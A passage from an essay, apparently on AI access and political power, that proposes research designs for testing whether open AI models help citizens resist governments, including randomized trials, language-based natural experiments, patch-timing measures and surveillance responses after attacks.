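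These figures leave out unpublished models. Companies could fill part of this gap in the evidence by telling an independent auditor when an internal model first reached each score. The auditor could publish the dates a year later, when they would reveal little to competitors. That would not cover a ministry that trains a model in secret, but past attacks might provide some evidence. If investigators find that spies had been exploiting a flaw for two years before any open model could find it, the spies were at least two years ahead on that flaw, whether because of AI or skilled people.

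The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 already counts against premise 2 for hosted access. Further evidence would include how often governments order such withdrawals and whether users can move to an equally good model within days.

### Whether people use AI to resist

Premise 3 needs evidence that people who get AI can do things against a powerful opponent that they could not do before. The best test would be a lottery in which 200 civic groups apply for AI assistants and computing power, and a foundation gives them to 100 groups chosen at random. After a year, the foundation would compare how many corruption complaints each half had won, how many members the police had arrested and how many groups had closed. If the groups with AI won more complaints and survived at least as often, that would support the premise. If they produced more documents but won nothing, or if the police arrested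 more of their members, that would count against it.

A trial of that size could detect only large effects. If the police arrested someone from 10 of the 100 groups without AI and 15 of the 100 groups with it, the difference could easily be due to chance. To reliably detect a difference between 10% and 15%, the foundation would need nearly 700 groups in each half. It would also have to keep records that the police would want, showing which groups work against the government and what happened to them.

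Researchers could gather evidence more cheaply by studying work whose results are public anyway. They could check whether journalists in poor countries publish more investigations of government contracts after a good open model becomes available in their language, and whether prosecutors then act on them. If investigations increased but prosecutions did not, that would suggest that access helps people expose abuses but not stop them.

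### Who gains more from the same model

Premise 4 concerns both a government and its opponents, so a good test has to give both the same model and observe what happens. Language may offer a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide people into groups much as a researcher would. Models have learned to handle different languages at different times, usually more because of how much text was available than because of local politics. Suppose an open model handles one of a country's languages well in March and another only a year later. During that year, both the police and the public have better AI in the regions where people speak the first language. The government has probably gained more if protests there become rarer or shorter than in the other regions and arrests of organisers increase, while its opponents have probably gained more if protests last longer and officials give way more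 often.

Such a result would also help researchers choose between Hirshleifer's ratio rule and his difference rule. If the state does better even though AI improved both sides in the same proportion, the difference rule fits. Measuring each side's improvement would be hard, but the effect on protest would be informative even without that measurement.

Researchers could also compare countries with and without hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve China, Russia or Iran, so people there use local or downloaded models, or disguise their location. A strong open release should change access more in a country without good hosted models than in one that already had them. Researchers would have to compare how much each group changes after the release, because the companies and governments excluded these countries partly on political grounds, and the two groups may already have differed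 for those reasons. Suppose the average protest campaign lengthens from 10 to 13 days in the excluded countries and from 10 to 11 days in similar countries with hosted access. The extra two days might be an effect of the release. Xu used this method to study the surveillance projects, but with about 3,000 counties and districts. There are far fewer countries, and a single war or election could distort the result.

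Short interruptions in access to AI are less useful as evidence. Italy's data-protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in April 2023, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. These episodes could show how much office workers depend on AI, but political movements take longer to develop, and many users switched to something else.

Secrecy is a problem for all these tests. Beraja and colleagues could study face recognition because China published its police contracts. A government can download an open-weight model without signing a contract, so researchers may not know when its police started using it.

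It is even harder to study why people don't protest. In data on unrest, a quiet town looks the same whether the police have arrested the organisers, people are too frightened to meet, or the mayor has solved the problem they were angry about. A breakdown of the surveillance system could help researchers distinguish between these explanations. If a city's cameras failed for two weeks and people who knew about it began to gather, fear had probably been keeping them at home. If nobody gathered, people may have been content or may not have noticed the failure. Interviews with emigrants could also help, though people who leave are probably angrier than those who stay.

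### What happens after misuse

Premise 5 depends on whether broad access leads to serious attacks and on how governments respond to them. For software, researchers could measure the balance between attack and defence after every major open release by recording how many days attackers need to exploit a flaw once a fix is public, and how many days pass before most users have installed the fix. Suppose attackers needed 20 days before a release and users 15, so most users had the fix before attacks began. If the release cuts these times to two days for attackers and ten for users, users are worse off even though they install fixes faster, because most of them are still unprotected when attacks begin. Users staying ahead of attackers through several releases would support the premise.

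Waiting to see whether an attack happens would be a dangerous way to assess the risk of biological weapons, and it would provide little evidence. If open weights brought a 0.1% yearly risk of a pandemic like Covid, a little less than Greenblatt estimated, the chance of seeing no such pandemic in *n* years would be 0.999^*n*. It would take about 3,000 years without one to be 95% confident that the risk was lower than 0.1% a year. Ten years without one after a release would therefore be almost no evidence that the risk was lower.

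Researchers could gather safer evidence by giving beginners harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as an attack, with half the beginners using an AI model and half using only a search engine. If both groups failed equally often, an attack by an untrained person would seem less likely. If the AI group succeeded much more often, the worry would be more serious, although a real attacker would also need to get materials and avoid being caught. The trials would need to be repeated for each much stronger model.

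Government responses are easier to study, because ordinary terrorist attacks are common enough to compare. Researchers could record which surveillance powers each government adopted afterwards, whom they covered and whether they ended. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress curtailed it in 2015. Xu contrasts this retreat with the steady growth of surveillance in dictatorships, whose rulers care less about public opinion and the courts. The American case gives some support to both sides, because surveillance of the whole population followed an attack and lasted for more than a decade, but a functioning legislature cut it back after a leak.

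Even a long list of such cases would need careful reading, because a government that already wants more surveillance can use an attack as a pretext. One clue is whether officials drafted the surveillance law before the attack. If they did, restricting access to AI might have prevented the attack but not the surveillance.
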